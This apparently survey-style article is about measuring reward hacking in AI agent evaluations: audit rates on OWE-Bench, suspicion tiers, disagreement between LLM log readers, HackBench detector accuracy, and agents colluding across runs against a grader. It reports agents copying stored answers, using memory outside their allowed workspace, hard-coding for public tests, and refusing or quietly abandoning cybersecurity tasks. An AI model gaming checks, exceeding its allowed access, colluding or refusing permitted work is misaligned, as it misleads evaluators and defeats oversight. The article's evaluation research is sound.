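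Cole and colleagues accepted stated reasoning as evidence of an exploit but never required it, because some models show much more of their reasoning than others. GPT-6.1 Sol tried to reconstruct hidden answers by searching for the random seeds behind them. If two agents did this and only one wrote that it wanted the answers, a rule requiring a written admission would count only that agent, and the model with less visible reasoning would look more honest. Commands are easier to compare across models, but they show an agent's purpose only when the act has no other likely explanation, so the search probably misses exploits that resemble ordinary work.

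The audit found exploit attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3%. It left out eleven borderline cases, such as an agent that took measurements with an edited copy of a checking program, or one that briefly edited a local build script. Either could be part of honest testing. Cole and colleagues published these cases with their run and step numbers, so a reader who disagrees can add them and get 49 runs, or 1.7%.

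Ten of the 38 attempts were also debatable. They came from a task in which the agent writes a program to turn unfamiliar drawings into three-dimensional models. The agents' programs instead returned stored copies of published examples, or pieces of them, chosen by part name. Without these ten, the rate is 1.0%.

Only eight attempts earned any reward. Six were stored copies, and in the other two the agent used scratch memory outside the workspace that the task allowed. Cole and colleagues set all eight scores to zero, which lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and changed no ranks. Three of the eight had already scored 0% on the leaderboard's scale, because the task's baseline is the score of a stored copy.

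Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate of attempts, 5.3%, but seven of its eleven attempts were on one task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had none in 208 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, even if the log readers missed no attempts.

The hidden cases had a much larger effect on scores than the audit did. In its seven attempts on that task, Argon wrote fast paths for the functions in the public examples, and all seven failed the hidden checks. Across the models, finished work scored 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. Grading on the visible cases alone would have inflated the scores and moved Argon from eighth place to fifth. Most of this gap isn't exploitation, since an honest solution can also fail under new conditions.

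### Three rates from one set of runs

The OWE-Bench figures already show that the rate depends on what the evaluator counts. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, make the categories explicit. Their benchmark, from October 2026, has agents repair faults in running business software, with 20 tasks and 3,000 runs. A language model reads each run and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. There are three tiers, each a subset of the one before:

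- Undesirable behaviour (a score of at least 0.3): the agent looks for solution files, for example, usually without affecting the result.
- Deliberate exploit (at least 0.85): the agent plans to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair, perhaps by substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting fix.
- Successful exploit: a deliberate exploit in a run that also earned the award.

With GPT-6 Astra as the reader, 68.3% of runs fell in the first tier and 3.2% in the second, so the third can't exceed 3.2%. Someone could report that about two thirds of these runs involved reward hacking, or about one in thirty, depending on which tier they counted.

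Cole and colleagues didn't use these tiers, but their counts fit them roughly.

| Tier | OWE-Bench runs | Share of 2,912 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable behaviour, including the borderline cases | At least 49 | At least 1.7% |
| Deliberate exploit | 38 | 1.3% |
| Exploit in a run that earned reward | 8 | 0.3% |

The first rate is useful for studying how agents behave, and the last for judging whether to trust the scores. Even the last rate can overstate how much exploits affected the scores, because an exploit and a reward can occur in the same run without one causing the other. For example, nobody has measured how much the scratch memory contributed to the two OWE-Bench scores. Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary records could establish a causal link for almost none of the attempts in the runs that people labelled for BenchShield.

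The choice of model to read the logs matters as much as the choice of tier. Fu and colleagues compared four models on the 2,272 runs that all four scored.

| Reader | Runs in the first tier | Runs in the second tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

Astra flagged more than four times as many runs as Opus 5, and the two agreed on categories only slightly more often than expected by chance (κ = 0.121). But readers often ranked the runs in a similar order. Between Opus 5.5 and Astra, κ was only 0.204, while the rank correlation of their suspicion scores was 0.854. They largely agreed on which runs were more suspicious but disagreed on how suspicious a run must be to count as misconduct. One reader's comparison of agents may therefore be more reliable than the percentages it gives.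 Fu and colleagues caution that agreement between readers doesn't show which of them is right.

The sample may also be skewed. Opus 5.5 refused to read 696 of the 3,000 runs, and the comparison leaves those out. If the refused runs were more likely to contain attacks, all the rates in the table are too low.

Logs can also show that an agent's false report was an honest mistake. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues had an outside process restore a fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, and the grader failed all 11. The tool results in each of those runs included a test that had succeeded just before the fault returned, so the agents had been overconfident but had not invented a success.

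### Errors in both directions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should routinely read logs. People use a benchmark score to infer that an agent has an ability, that the ability will be useful elsewhere and that the agent is safe to deploy. A pass or fail alone can't support any of these inferences, because very different runs can end in the same result.

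In some of their cases, scores were too high. Web agents copied published answers, much as agents did on GAIA, and an agent that had to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the code took the result from a text file instead. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a similar problem that the software company Poolside found while training a model. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and they traced the jump to project history left in the task files.

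In other cases, the logs revealed scores that were too low:

- A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's collection of tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- CORE-Bench accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.
- Installing missing software packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10%.
- Some models refused cybersecurity tasks or quietly stopped working on them, and the grader recorded both as failures.

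An audit for exploits alone would miss all of these, and its corrections could only lower scores. Cole and colleagues therefore also searched the OWE-Bench runs for unfair failures.

In the paper's longest case, Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks defective. Excluding those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, and they conclude that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' ability. The averages alone don't establish this, because they imply a pass^5 of only 1.6% on the defective tasks, and removing any 25 tasks that almost no agent passes would roughly double the average. The search also began with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and examined only failed runs, so it could find false fails but not false passes. The 40.0% measures performance only on the remaining tasks, and agents might do better or worse on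 repaired versions of the defective ones.

The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for something the policy forbade.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators first decide which inference they want to test, then check that the logs contain the full instructions and actions. Evaluators should then write precise criteria, compare the reader's labels with human ones, and check how the labels relate to success. The last step matters because an exploit that occurs almost only in failed runs does little to inflate a score. In OWE-Bench, 30 of the 38 exploit attempts earned no credit.

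Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks wouldn't make searching logs unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. SWE-bench Verified supports this, since its exposed project history went unnoticed until newer models began to use it. How an agent wins also matters, because a benchmark should predict performance elsewhere. This argument is convincing for an agent that copies an answer file, since a customer's system won't contain one, but less so for an unexpected solution that would work just as well in real use.

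A more practical worry is that language models have to do most of the log reading, so their mistakes replace the grader's. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. Researchers can measure whether it is easy enough.

### How good the readers are

Meta's HackBench, from October 2026, tests how well models can find exploits in long logs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, assembled 169 runs in which agents worked on machine learning research, each with at least one exploitative command. The median run had 264 commands, of which one was exploitative. The reader sees the whole run with numbered commands and must return the numbers of the exploitative ones. For each run,

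precision = exploitative commands flagged / all commands flagged

recall = exploitative commands flagged / all exploitative commands

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. If a run has one exploitative command and the reader flags it along with one that isn't exploitative, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over the 169 runs. Claude Opus 5 was the best reader, with a precision of 69.68, a recall of 72.64 and an F1 of 64.88. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same recall (68.55) but a precision of only 54.84, so it flagged many more commands that were not exploits. GLM-5.2 had an F1 of 32.33.

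These scores understate how well the models detect that a run contains an exploit. A model that flags only the command next to the exploitative one gets an F1 of 0 for that run, even though it correctly detected a problem. The test can't show how often a model would flag a run without an exploit, because all 169 runs contain one.

How Li and colleagues built the benchmark may also affect the scores. Agents seldom exploited the tasks when the instructions forbade it, so only 41 of the runs contain natural exploits. For the other 128, GLM-5.2 inserted exploitative commands into real runs and adjusted the later outputs to match. Two other models checked the results, and people settled disagreements between them. GPT-5.6 Sol selected the candidates for the 41 natural cases, so the benchmark omits any natural exploits that model missed. Recall on natural exploits is therefore probably lower than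 the recall measured on HackBench.

Language models detect exploits better when the exploits are more obvious. Gabor and colleagues found a language model highly effective at detecting exploitation in unambiguous cases on EvilGenie, where exploits include hard-coded answers and edited test files. These are probably easier to recognise than one command among hundreds. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found that the ratio of honest to exploited runs substantially affects how well models detect exploits. A model tested on equal numbers of each may therefore perform differently on a benchmark where exploits are rare.

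Both kinds of error change the reported exploitation rate. If r is the true share of exploited runs, s is the share of those that the reader catches, and f is the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

The table assumes that the reader catches 73% of exploited runs. That figure is Opus 5's recall for commands, used here as an illustration because HackBench doesn't measure recall for whole runs.

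| Honest runs wrongly flagged | Reported rate if the true rate is 1.3% | Reported rate if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 22.6% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 25.4% |

When exploitation is rare, the reader overstates the rate because false alarms outnumber missed exploits. In the last row, it reports more than four times the low true rate, and 84% of the runs it flags contain no exploit. When exploitation is common, it misses more exploits than it raises false alarms, so it understates the rate. These errors also make agents look more alike. The higher true rate is 23 times the lower one, but in the last row the higher reported rate is only about four times the lower.

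When people check every flagged run, as Cole and colleagues did and METR's reviewers do, they remove most false alarms but can't find the attempts that the reader missed. If OWE-Bench's readers also caught only 73% of the attempts, the 38 they found would imply a total of about 52, or 1.8% of runs. To estimate how many attempts were missed, an evaluator has to reread a random sample of unflagged runs or plant known exploits among them.

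### When runs affect one another

All these calculations assume that runs are independent, which isn't always true. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that agents under evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 cooperated across runs to attack a grader, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

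The pass^k formula works for tasks that an agent always passes or always fails, but it does not hold when what happens in one run changes the chance of success in another.

Such contact makes an average less certain than the number of runs suggests. If n runs each succeed with probability p, and the results of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

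With 100 runs and a correlation of 0.1, the last factor is 10.9, so the average is about as uncertain as an average of nine independent runs.

Contact between agents can also change the exploitation rate. Suppose each of five agents attempting a task has a 10% chance of finding an exploit by itself. If they work separately, the expected exploitation rate is 10%, and the chance that all five runs contain the exploit is one in 100,000. If any agent that finds the exploit shares it in time for the others to use it, and they do, the chance that all five runs contain it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The expected rate is also 41%, although no agent has become better at finding exploits. If the exploit earns a pass, pass^5 rises too, which makes the agent look more reliable.

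Giving each run a fresh copy of the environment helps only if the runs don't share a service through which one can affect another. If they might share one, evaluators can repeat the whole batch in separate systems and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between batches. They also need to compare logs across runs, because a single log may show a correct answer with no sign of where it came from.
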